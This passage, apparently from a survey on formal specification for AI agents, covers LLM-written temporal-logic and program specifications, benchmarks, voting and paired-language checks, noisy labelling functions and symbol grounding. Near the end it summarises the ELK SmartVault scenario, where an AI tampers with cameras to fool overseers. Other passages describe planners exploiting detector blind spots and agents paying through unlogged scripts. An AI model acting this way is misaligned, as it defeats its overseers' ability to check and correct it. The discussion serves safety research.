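This seems to say that the light comes on and then stays off. But take a trace in which the light is on at steps 1 and 3 and off at every other step. Step 1 does not satisfy the part in brackets, because the light comes on again later. Step 3 does, and F needs only one such step, so the formula accepts a trace in which the light is on twice. The people who wrote it apparently took "eventually" to mean "the first time". Twelve of the 57 students, three of the 11 and two of the researchers made this error. A correct version is

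¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

which keeps the light off until the one step at which it is on. A shop trying to rule out double payments could easily make the same slip, since F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund) accepts a run with two refunds as long as another step follows the second.

Writing formulas caused more errors than reading them because English often leaves timing implicit. "If the light is red, the door is shut" doesn't specify whether the rule covers this moment or every moment, so a writer has to supply the operator that a reader would see in the formula. Participants also wrote "and" where they needed "and then", and some assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula specifies otherwise.

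But part of the difference may come from the scoring. A reader who misunderstands "until" can still translate red U green as "Red is on until green is on" and be marked correct, while a wrong formula fails an exact comparison. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces partly for this reason. They also attributed 18 of the wrong formulas in the second round to reasonable alternative readings of the English. For example, "will turn on" may or may not imply that the light is off now.

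Inspection depends mostly on reading, and the researchers' 15% error rate is for reading one short formula. If a specification had 20 clauses of similar difficulty and errors were independent, a researcher would have about a 96% chance of misreading at least one (1 − 0.85²⁰). Typical clauses may be easier, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed misunderstandings. Their participants also had no tools to help them, and all the students took the same course at one university.

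Participants leaned towards approval in these data too. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements about traces and found that participants did well overall but had more trouble recognising a trace that violates a formula than one that satisfies it.

Better notation can prevent some mistakes, though it would not make an author think of a case like the double payment. In the version of LTL that the second-round students used, *after* applies to a single statement, but some students used it as in English, to connect two events. The tool accepted what they wrote as a formula with a different meaning. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language the tool is built on, have since agreed to a change that makes this misuse a syntax error.

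### A specification that experts approved

Expert reviewers labelled a two-line specification "strong" despite a gap of that kind. Lahiri describes how GPT-4 wrote the specification in Dafny, a programming language in which authors state what a function must achieve and a verifier checks the code against that statement. The function was meant to return the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates.

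Both statements are true of every correct answer, which may be why the reviewers were satisfied. They are also true of an empty list, which has no elements to break either rule, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass verification. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this, because an element must then appear in the result exactly when it appears in both inputs.

An automated test found the fault. The method, which Lahiri (2024) proposed in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses sample inputs and their correct outputs. A good specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3], but the original specification also accepts [2] and the empty list. Across the whole evaluation, such tests exposed three specifications that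 reviewers had mislabelled and two that contained copying errors.

Somebody still has to supply the correct outputs, and the altered outputs need to resemble mistakes that programs actually make. *DafnyCert* (2026) presents a tool that produces certificates showing whether a specification is weak or strong, and anyone can check these certificates without trusting the tool. A strong specification can still describe the wrong behavior. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One user wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. A specification can define either result completely, so testing its strength won't show which one the user wanted.

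### Asking about cases instead

People who can't see the fault in a formula may still recognise a bad outcome. Several researchers therefore propose asking users to judge concrete cases and having a program work out what their answers imply for the specification.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system built on this idea. A programmer describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then has the programmer judge the test that splits the candidates most evenly, so that either answer eliminates many of them. In one example, the function should recognise two lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder shows the programmer a test in which the function accepts "aa_bb_cc". The programmer says the test is wrong,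 and TiCoder discards every program that accepts that input.

In a study with 15 programmers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that participants evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%, according to Lahiri. Participants also reported less mental effort. The gain was much larger than any in the experiments with formulas, but the study was small and used short functions whose results a programmer can check at a glance. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that the method may not work for tests that users can't judge. In a larger simulation, the share of tasks that a model's first suggestion solved rose by about 46 percentage points after five questions, but the answers came from a reference solution instead of a user, so they were never wrong.

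Tests of this kind cover single inputs and outputs. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) studied behaviour over time in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, where people taught a robot to set a dinner table. The robot assigned probabilities to candidate LTL formulas, performed the task in the way whose acceptability was most uncertain, and asked the person to accept or reject the result. The average similarity between what it learned and the true specification was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92). However, the candidates all followed one template, which covered conditions that must always hold, events that must eventually happen, and the order of events.

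Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, search far more widely. Their program starts with traces that the user has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and lists every LTL formula up to a certain size that fits the labels. It then finds a trace that one of these formulas accepts and another rejects, and asks the user whether it is acceptable, so either answer rules out at least one formula.

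In the paper's main example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the program's best guess is that every pickup must be followed by a delivery sometime later. The program has the user label a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which fits that guess but not what the user wants. The user rejects the run, which counts against that guess. The program arrives at the right formula after 16 labels, and the user never has to read a formula.

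When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the intended one for all 36 test specifications. It needed about 16 labels on average where any sequence of events was possible. But Roy and Huang used a simulated user that never made a mistake, and they leave human users and wrong labels to future work. A wrong label would make the program remove the correct formula, because it removes every formula that conflicts with a label.

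The specifications in the main tests were also limited in size, with at most seven parts, counting each operator and proposition. The refund formula has nine, even if W counts as one operator, and the program doesn't include W. In a single trial that allowed formulas of nine parts, the program generated 31 million formulas.

Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that compares only a few candidates before stopping, and then checked the final formula on random runs. If the formula agrees with the user's labels on all of 60 random runs, it is wrong on at most 5% of such runs, with 95% confidence. In environments such as a simulated taxi or office, the shortcut ended with a wrong formula 135 times, and 60 random runs exposed only three of these. The faults that the checks missed affected an estimated 0.2% of random runs or fewer. But an agent pursuing a goal doesn't behave at random, and may regularly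 hit a fault that is rare in random runs.

These systems can only test for differences between their candidates. If every program that TiCoder's language model writes contains the same mistake, no test will separate them on that point. Roy and Huang avoid this by listing all formulas up to a given size. With *refund* as a proposition and a large enough size limit, their program would eventually present a run with two refunds, which any shopkeeper would reject. It could never check whether the amount was right, because none of the three propositions mentions an amount.

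### What inspection is worth

A formula still lets reviewers check conclusively what it permits, which a trained network or a vague instruction doesn't. If two people disagree about whether the refund formula permits double payment, they can run the trace to find out. Once somebody finds a fault, they can demonstrate it to anyone, including readers who aren't good at logic, and check that the repair removes it. Tools can also search the formula for surprising cases, and ARIA is now funding this kind of help for auditors.

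A reader's approval is much weaker evidence that a specification is correct. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 specifications, 20 of which have a serious fault. The reviewer leans towards approval, as Siu's participants did, and approves 72 of the 80 good ones and 12 of the 20 faulty ones. About 14% of the approved specifications (12 of 84) are faulty, compared with 20% before the review. Asking the reviewer which approvals they are least sure about would probably not reveal the 12, since participants in the experiment were almost as confident when they were wrong.

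## Can language models write the formulas correctly?

Users give a general-purpose agent its tasks in ordinary language. Nearly every task needs a new formula, and most users couldn't write one. Even the researchers who took part in Greenman and colleagues' study, who knew some LTL, got 28% of their formulas wrong. So a language model would have to write most of the formulas, often for a user who can't tell whether they are right.

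A formula can be well-formed, meaning that it follows the grammar of its language, without meaning what the request meant. Suppose a shop manager writes "never pay a refund without approval", and a model translates this as

G(refund → F approved)

Any LTL tool will accept this formula, but F covers the current step and later ones, so the formula requires approval at the same step as the refund or afterward. It allows a run in which the agent pays at step 2 and gets approval at step 3, and it rejects the run from the refund example in which approval came first. A program that can find a missing bracket on its own still can't find this mistake without other evidence of what the manager meant.

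### Valid files that describe the wrong task

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models make mistakes of this kind. Its benchmark uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for automated planning, which splits a task into two files. The domain file describes the available actions and their effects, so it acts as the world model. The problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Each model received a domain file and an English description, and had to write the problem file. A program called a planner could then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

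The benchmark contains 145,918 descriptions, each with a correct problem file. They come from three simple domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

Grading the answers is hard because many different files can describe the same task. Zuo and colleagues' program first turns each file into graphs that link the objects to the facts about them. It then completes the goal by adding every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached. If there are only two blocks, for example, "a is on b" implies that b is on the table and that the robot's hand is empty, so a file may leave those facts out. Finally, it looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues prove that this procedure grades correctly, but they had to separately work out an efficient way to complete goals for each domain, which is one reason there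 are only three domains.

A program could read 96.1% of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. In about 70% of cases, a planner could therefore have produced a valid plan for the wrong task. The best result, 34.2%, came from Google's Gemma 2 27B after further training on the benchmark's own examples.

Dantas and colleagues cite these two figures when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. But the figures describe models from 2024, and many of the failures came from declaring object types that the block and ball domains don't use, rather than from misunderstanding the task. The models probably declared them because other versions of those domains use types. Accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored the type declarations.

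GPT-4o did even worse at LTL. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which presents a rival translation system, reports that 67.4% of GPT-4o's formulas were well-formed and only 8.3% had the right meaning. Five worked examples in the prompt raised these figures to 78.2% and 14.7%. The main cause was the choice of propositions, as the model often used names that were not on the list it had been given. Software can catch an invented name by comparing the formula with the list, but it can't catch the wrong choice between two listed names, such as *approved* instead of *verified*.

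### Newer models

The 2024 numbers are out of date, but models still write valid specifications that are incorrect. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave a model up to three attempts to write each problem file. After each attempt, software checked that the file was readable, consistent with the domain and solvable, and a language model critic compared it with the English description. The files often passed all these checks but still differed from the correct ones. Most experiments used a small older model, GPT-4.1 mini, as both writer and critic, but Rosa and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, especially on problems with time and quantities.

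Some of those differences may be harmless. For domains outside Planetarium's three, Rosa and colleagues compared the listed facts without first adding the facts that the goals imply, so a file that left out an implied fact would not match one that included it.

Models do much better when they translate only the goal and are given the domain and the list of objects. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on this task in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. Colleagues at their company, most of them without PDDL experience, wrote 90 short goals, largely for testing video games. The models translated between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, and a PDDL expert reviewed any formula that didn't match a reference answer.

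Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the domain, and the correct response was to say so. The six models wrote a formula anyway in 18 of 270 such cases (45 per model), which account for about half of all their errors. An earlier prompt that gave no examples of why a goal might be inexpressible led to many more of these errors. They matter for a general-purpose agent because its users don't know which propositions exist. If a customer asks for half the refund as store credit and the shop has no proposition for store credit, no formula the model writes can express the request.

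### What GPT-5's contracts missed

Programming tasks allow a more thorough test, because researchers can run a formula against programs known to be right or wrong. Richter and Wehrheim (2025) did this in *Beyond Postconditions* with contracts for 164 short Python functions. A contract has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must then be true of the output. The models received each function's name, inputs and English description, but not its code.

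The first test checked for false alarms, which are inputs on which a correct program appears to break the contract. A verifier searched for one for up to 60 seconds, and a contract passed if it found none. GPT-5's contracts passed 81.1% of the time, but when the prompt asked only for a postcondition, 13.0% passed, mostly because the models didn't exclude inputs the function was never meant to handle.

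A contract that accepted everything would also pass that test, so Richter and Wehrheim also tested the contracts on faulty variants of each program, typically about 55. Of the GPT-5 contracts that had raised no false alarm, 39.5% rejected every faulty variant. One sentence in the paper describes this figure as a share of all contracts, but the definition of the measure and the caption of the results table both limit it to contracts that raised no false alarm. On that reading, roughly 32% of all GPT-5 contracts raised no false alarm and rejected every faulty variant (0.811 × 0.395).

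Even 39.5% is an overestimate, because the researchers supplied inputs known to expose the faults. When the verifier had to find such inputs itself, the figure fell to 29.9%.

An earlier method produced a typical weak formula for a function that should return the largest prime factor of a number. The formula required the result to be a prime factor but did not require it to be the largest, so for 30 it would accept 2 or 3 as well as 5.

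Weak formulas can still be useful for finding bugs. In a second test, on real programming mistakes, expert contracts let the verifier find 19 bugs, and contracts from GPT-5 let it find 14 of those. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by earlier models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. A formula that catches only some bugs helps someone looking for them, but someone who treats a passed check as proof of safety needs the formula to exclude them all.

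### Why voting can pick the wrong formula

GPT-5 wrote ten contracts for each of 164 functions. For 83 functions, at least one of the ten passed both tests. So GPT-5 often wrote a good formula, but identifying it was difficult without a correct program to compare it with.

An obvious way to choose among a model's sampled formulas is to take a vote. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, groups the formulas that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins. The right formula can win without a majority. If five of 30 samples are right and the other 25 are all wrong in different ways, the right formula gets five votes and no other formula gets more than one.

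Voting fails when the errors are correlated, that is, when the wrong samples tend to contain the same mistake. Dai and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks. Task 135 asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They had Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 formulas for it. Five were correct. Eight shared a mistake, which in words was

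the result is −1, or it is the last position where the list goes down.

The wrong formula wins the vote eight to five. Its first half has no condition, so the formula accepts −1 for every list. With positions counted from 0, the right answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6. A faulty program that never checks position 1 returns −1, and the formula accepts that answer too.

More samples would make this worse. If the model keeps producing the two formulas at the same rates, 300 samples will contain about 80 of the wrong one and 50 of the right one, and the right one is much less likely to outnumber the wrong one than it was with 30 samples. Asking several different models may not help either, because Dai and colleagues note that errors are also correlated across models.

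### Two languages for the same task

In October 2026, Dai and colleagues proposed a way to make shared mistakes less likely. A model writes the specification separately in two specially built languages, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves a version in one language equivalent to a version in the other.

The two languages must divide formulas into different parts. If they only used different words for the same parts, the model could repeat its mistake word for word. The system first has the model write ten ordinary formulas for the task. An algorithm then cuts these into fragments, each of which becomes a term in one of the new languages. It chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten formulas but always divide them differently. For "if the refund is approved, the agent pays it", one language might have two terms, "if the refund is approved, then …" and "the agent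 pays it". The other might have three, "if … then …", "the refund is approved" and "the agent pays it". The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the solver looks for a match.

Dai and colleagues tested this on an extended version of HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder problems from programming competitions. They used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, running Qwen both with and without extended reasoning. A formula counted as correct if it accepted every reference answer and rejected the output of every faulty program they tried. They compared the method with voting and with a round-trip check, which keeps a formula if its meaning stays the same after a model translates it into English and back. The table averages the results over the three model settings.

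| Method | HumanEval+: accepted formulas that were correct | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted formula | LiveCodeBench: accepted formulas that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every well-formed formula | 32% | – | 19% | – |
| Round-trip check | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Voting | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Paired languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

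The top row also measures 2026 models directly, and most of their well-formed formulas were wrong. Both models are small and fast, and stronger models would probably do better.

The paper's headline gains of 12.0% and 42.9% are relative. Compared with the best alternative for each model setting, the gains are about 5 percentage points on HumanEval+ (from 55% to 60%) and 14 on LiveCodeBench (from 43% to 57%). In one of the six comparisons, the round-trip check did slightly better than paired languages. The advantage of paired languages is larger if every task counts equally, regardless of how many formulas the system accepted for it. They then beat voting by 22 points, although the 95% confidence interval is wide (7 to 37 points).

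Much of the improvement comes from accepting no formula for many tasks, which the method did for 70% of HumanEval+ tasks and 91% of LiveCodeBench tasks. This is often the right choice, because the model's first ten formulas included a correct one for only 39% and 13% of tasks, respectively. But the voting method used for comparison always accepts the largest group, however small, so some of the difference might disappear if voting could also abstain when the result was close. The design of the two languages also seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues built them from separate halves of the sample formulas, without forcing them to differ in structure, the share of accepted formulas that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms.

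Using the two new languages reduced correlated errors modestly. On HumanEval+, when two formulas written in the ordinary language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time, compared with 22% for wrong formulas from the two new languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

About 40% of the accepted formulas still failed the tests for correctness. On HumanEval+, most of these were probably too strict, or the solver ran out of time on them, because the accepted formulas that allowed every correct answer rejected 98.6% of the faulty programs. Rejecting correct programs is less dangerous than accepting faulty ones when the aim is to keep bad code out. The method also accepted some plainly wrong formulas, usually when none of the ten formulas it started from was right. It builds both languages from those ten, so a mistake they all share can carry over into both.

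### Consistent translations of the wrong text

Disagreement between the languages can reveal that the request is unclear. Another HumanEval task asks whether one word contains a second word or any rotation of it (as "bca" is a rotation of "abc"), but doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. For that case, eight of ten formulas in one of the paired languages required "false", while all ten in the other required "true". Among the ordinary formulas, "true" had won the vote by 13 to two, so voting would have hidden the ambiguity. Dai and colleagues suggest that a system could use such conflicts to decide what to ask the user.

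But if both languages had led to "true", the system would have accepted it without asking anyone. "True" happened to be the answer the benchmark counted as correct, but another user might not have wanted it. Agreement is evidence that the model translated the text consistently, but the solver has no information beyond the text.

Suppose the manager's only instruction is "verify customers before you refund them, and pay every refund that is approved". A perfect translator would write the refund formula in both languages, and the solver would prove the two versions equivalent, but both would still allow the double payment.

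## Who decides whether a proposition is true of the world?

Even a formula that exactly matches its author's intent depends on its propositions being labelled correctly. The refund formula forbids a payment until *verified* is true, but it doesn't specify how to find out whether a customer is genuine. Critics therefore object that logic moves the hard problem into the propositions without solving it. In a rule such as "don't pay a thief", "don't" is easy to formalise, but the labelling function has to tell a thief from a customer, which is hard.

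How much force this objection has depends on the proposition.

### From a tool call to a harm

A specification might use four propositions: the agent called the refund tool, the shop verified the customer, the customer consented, and someone was harmed. A solver handles them all the same way because it works only with their names, but the labelling functions that determine whether each one is true have little in common.

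For the tool call, the labelling function reads a log. It can err, but in ways that engineers know well. A call may time out after the money has left, so the log shows a failure and the agent pays again. The agent may also reach the payment system by a route that nobody logs, such as a script it writes and runs itself. Engineers can find such faults by comparing the log with the bank statement.

Verifying a customer's identity requires a test, such as a password or a code sent to their phone. A thief who has stolen the phone can pass the test, and a customer who has changed their number can fail it. But there is a fact about who the customer is, and the shop will often learn it when the real customer complains. The shop can then estimate how often the test is wrong, although the estimate comes late and omits fraud that victims never notice.

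There may be no record of whether a customer consented. A labelling function could check for a ticked box, or a language model could look for a "yes" in the conversation. But people tick boxes without reading them, and a customer who types "fine, go ahead" may think they are accepting store credit when the agent has asked about closing their account. Two careful reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the customer consented. The agent also writes half of the conversation, so how it words its question can affect the label.

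Harm is even harder to label, because it may occur after the trace has ended and to people no sensor observes. If an agent's advice leads someone to stop taking a medicine, the damage may appear months later, and its cause may still be unclear. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to predict it, so its labelling function needs its own world model. Someone must also decide borderline cases, much as courts decide what counts as "reasonable".

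Labelling functions further along this order are harder to write, and their error rates are harder to measure. An engineer can measure how often a log is wrong, but measuring the error rate of a harm detector requires a better source of truth to compare it with. The probability of a grounding error may therefore be unknown as well as large.

Researchers mostly work with propositions whose truth a program can look up or calculate. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026), which uses temporal logic to specify tasks for robots, includes propositions stating that one object is on another or that an object is closed. Software written for each benchmark defines these propositions.

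### Small errors over long runs

A labelling function that is nearly always right can still disrupt long runs. For example, a monitor might raise a false alarm at 0.1% of steps and stop the agent each time. If the errors are independent, they compound like the model errors in Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, so the monitor would wrongly stop about 63% of faultless 1,000-step runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), compared with about 2% of 20-step runs.

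The chance of missing a violation grows in the same way. If a detector has a 1% chance of missing each bad plan and examines 100 independent bad plans, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, also about 63%.

Real errors are seldom independent. If all the false alarms come from a camera that misreads one room, they may fall in as few as 0.1% of runs, but the same rate per step will stop every run if the alarms are spread evenly, one to a run. Evaluators therefore need to measure how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

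The most serious problem arises when an optimiser, such as a planning program, searches for a plan that the detector will accept. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which ten are good and 990 are bad. The detector accepts all the good plans and rejects 99% of the bad ones. It is right about 99% of the plans, but it accepts about ten bad plans along with the ten good ones, so about half of the plans it accepts are bad. If the bad plans are shorter, as they may be when they skip a safety step, a planner that chooses the shortest accepted plan will nearly always choose a bad one.

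A detector's average accuracy depends on how often each kind of plan appears in the test set. An optimiser changes those frequencies by discarding the plans the detector catches and keeping the ones it misses. A more capable planner, which can consider a million plans instead of a thousand, will find more of the detector's mistakes even without any intent to deceive.

### Reward machines with unreliable labels

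Reward machines are automata that track an agent's progress through a task. One wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for an agent to estimate the machine's state when the labels are uncertain.

In their simplest task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. For each cell of a grid, it has only an estimate of the probability that digging there yields gold.

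The first method, Naive, treats the more likely answer as fact. One cell contains pyrite, but the robot estimates a 60% chance that it contains gold. The robot often digs there, counts the gold as collected and goes straight to the depot.

The second method, Independent Belief Updating, tracks probabilities but treats every label as independent of the others. If the robot digs in a cell that it estimates is 30% likely to contain gold, it becomes 30% sure that it has gold. Digging there again raises this to 51%, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 97% after ten. But every dig in the same cell gives the same result, so the right figure is 30% however often the robot digs. In the experiments, the robot did dig repeatedly in the same cell.

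More realistic tasks produced similar failures. In a driving task, the Naive agent often reversed through a red light. Its only camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light when it entered the junction backwards, and it had no way to represent the possibility that the light was red. In a cleaning task, the agent that treated labels as independent often stayed in the hall. Each chore had a small chance of needing no work, and the agent counted this chance again at every step until it was confident that the kitchen was clean.

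These agents were trained on true rewards, so they gained nothing from a wrong label. An agent rewarded according to the labels would have an incentive to look for blind spots like the one behind the car.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Dependency Modelling, trains a neural network to estimate the machine's state directly from everything the agent has observed, so the network can learn which errors tend to occur together. With a simpler version that counts only the first dig in each cell, the gold-mining robot dug in several different cells. Across all four tasks, the method did about as well as an agent given the true labels. Li and colleagues also show that when an agent can observe only part of its environment, the other two methods can fail even with the best possible estimate of each label.

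The remedy requires a lot of labeled data. In each of the three larger tasks, the network learned from 2,000 runs with true labels. Each network also works for only one reward machine, so a general-purpose agent would need a new network for each new task. Li and colleagues warn that some events may be too rare for the network to learn, and serious violations are often rare.

They also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a ready-made labelling function for the driving task, giving it pictures of the scene and written descriptions of the propositions. It was nearly as useful as a classifier trained for the purpose. A ready-made labeller would suit a general-purpose agent much better, but they used GPT-4o's labels only with the two weaker methods.

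Noisy labels cause a further problem when a program learns the reward machine from examples instead of being given one, because the errors can become part of the specification. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for these errors. The method represents each label as a probability and searches for a short machine that fits the examples. The machine may contradict an example, but with a penalty, and the examples with the least uncertain labels get priority. The method learns a new machine whenever the agent completes a run that the current machine probably gets wrong.

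Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines, and better than agents that had only a general-purpose memory. But at the end of each run, the environment gave them an accurate signal of whether they had reached the goal. A refund agent gets no such signal, because a session with an impostor ends the same way as a session with a real customer.

### What a plan can't show

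Some propositions are neither true nor false until an agent acts. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model translates safety rules into the right formulas, whether its plans obey the rules, and whether a simulated household robot's movements obey them. In the translation test, GPT-5.5 matched the reference formula 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it 76% of the time.

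A checker can test many rules about the order of events from the plan alone. For example, if the plan turns the oven on, the checker can look for a later step that turns it off. But the plan "pick up the candle, put it on the shelf" doesn't show whether the robot will break the rule that a lit candle must never come within half a metre of anything flammable. That depends on the robot's route and on where flammable objects, such as towels, are.

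In another case, a robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet, which caused a collision because it was still holding the bottle. Swapping the two steps might not have helped, since the open door could then have blocked the way to the bottle. A rule about the order of the steps would not capture this risk, because safety depended on where the objects were.

The table shows how often each model reached its goal without breaking a rule.

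| Model | Plans that were successful and safe | Executed runs that were successful and safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6% | 11.1% |

The two columns come from different simulators and different sets of tasks, so the drop doesn't measure how many safe plans became unsafe when a robot carried them out. Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best score for plans and one of the worst for executed runs, which suggests that a check on plans is weak evidence about execution.

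Zhan and colleagues assume that the simulator provides correct labels, so their checker never has to identify a towel in a blurred image. They also leave out rules about heat exposure, soft objects and exact timing, because current simulators can't represent these well enough. They therefore test only rules for which the simulator can supply the labels.

Without such labels, a language model could judge whether a run was safe. Zhan and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, which correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, including those where it identified the wrong part as unsafe. Using the formal checker's feedback to improve an agent raised the share of safe runs by 10.8%, compared with 5.2% for the language model's feedback. This is good evidence for formal checking where the labels are reliable, but it doesn't show how well the checker would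 work in a real kitchen, where a camera and a classifier would have to produce the labels.

### The problem in philosophy and alignment theory

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. The standard answer in Harnad's time was that symbols get their meaning by being connected to the world "in the right way". He replied that picking out what the symbols refer to is much harder than this answer assumes. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the dictionary argument to formal languages such as first-order logic.

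*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad wanted to know how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, without a person to interpret them. A specification needs less, because the shop's staff already know what *verified* means. The formula works if the label is true exactly when the customer is who they claim to be. But Harnad's reply about connecting symbols to the world still applies, because somebody has to build that connection.

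He proposed that basic symbols should rest on learned detectors, which pick out the features that distinguish, say, a horse from anything that might be mistaken for one. He thought neural networks were a natural way to learn such features, and many labelling functions now work roughly like this. But an agent that can rearrange its surroundings or search through many plans may produce confusing cases that were missing from the training data, and the detector has to handle those too.

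Sometimes the label fails because the agent's model of the world has changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the agent can no longer tell which states meet its goal.

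He proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. For each state in the new model, a program finds a probability distribution over states in the old model, chosen to make the two models' predictions about the agent's observations and the results of its actions as similar as possible. In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that there are five. The program matches the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent still aims for the right-hand end.

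The program matches the middle square to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. If the goal had been to stand in the second square, the translation would have counted the middle square as half a success. In a formula, each proposition must be true or false, so somebody would have to decide whether standing in the middle square counted as standing in the second.

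De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it becomes too slow for large models. The problem can also arise without any change in physics. If a shop starts recording parcels instead of orders, *refund approved* may be true of one parcel and false of another in the same order, so an author has to decide what the old formula now means.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine what happens when the AI knows that a label is wrong. Their example is the SmartVault, a building where an AI protects a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. Both kinds satisfy G *diamond-visible*, but the owner wants G *diamond-safe*.

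More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues support adding them but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own AI.

The developers would rather have the AI report what it knows. To predict the video correctly, its model must in some way represent the tampering. They could train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in cases that people can't judge.

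But two different reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" converts what the AI knows into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, which people judge correctly. When the AI tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people make any mistakes in the training answers, training favours the human simulator, since it copies the mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one approach that compares two worlds in which a human simulator must give the same answer because they look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with a hacked camera.

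A labelling function can therefore pass every test its developers can check and still fail where it matters most. Christiano and colleagues sought a method that works in the worst case, and they don't claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The scenario also requires an AI that can plan well enough to make its overseers' sensors give false readings. A refund agent with five tools has few ways to do this, while a general-purpose agent with computer access may have many.

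### What the remedies cost

An author can avoid much of this by restricting formulas to events that machines record, as ContrAgent does. The grounding error then becomes very small, and reviewers can see exactly what the system checks. But the formula also covers less of what its author cares about, so failures such as paying an impostor become part of the specification gap. De Blanc rejects a similar solution, defining an agent's goal only in terms of the agent's inputs, because those inputs are a proxy for the outcomes people want and the agent may manipulate them. The restriction works well for rules such as "never call the payment tool twice" but badly for rules about consent or harm.

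A second option is to include the uncertainty about labels in the guarantee. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that a robot with noisy sensors can plan over a probability distribution of possible states, which makes the guarantee probabilistic too. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) apply this to tasks such as "go to region 1, then region 2" when the robot has only probabilities for where the regions are and replans as it goes. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025), a robot gathers more information when it is unsure.

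The resulting guarantee is weaker and takes more computation to obtain. Li and colleagues note that earlier methods for uncertain labels nearly always required an environment small enough for a program to list its states. The probabilities also have to be right. The robot that kept digging in one cell shows how a careful calculation can go wrong if it ignores correlations between errors.

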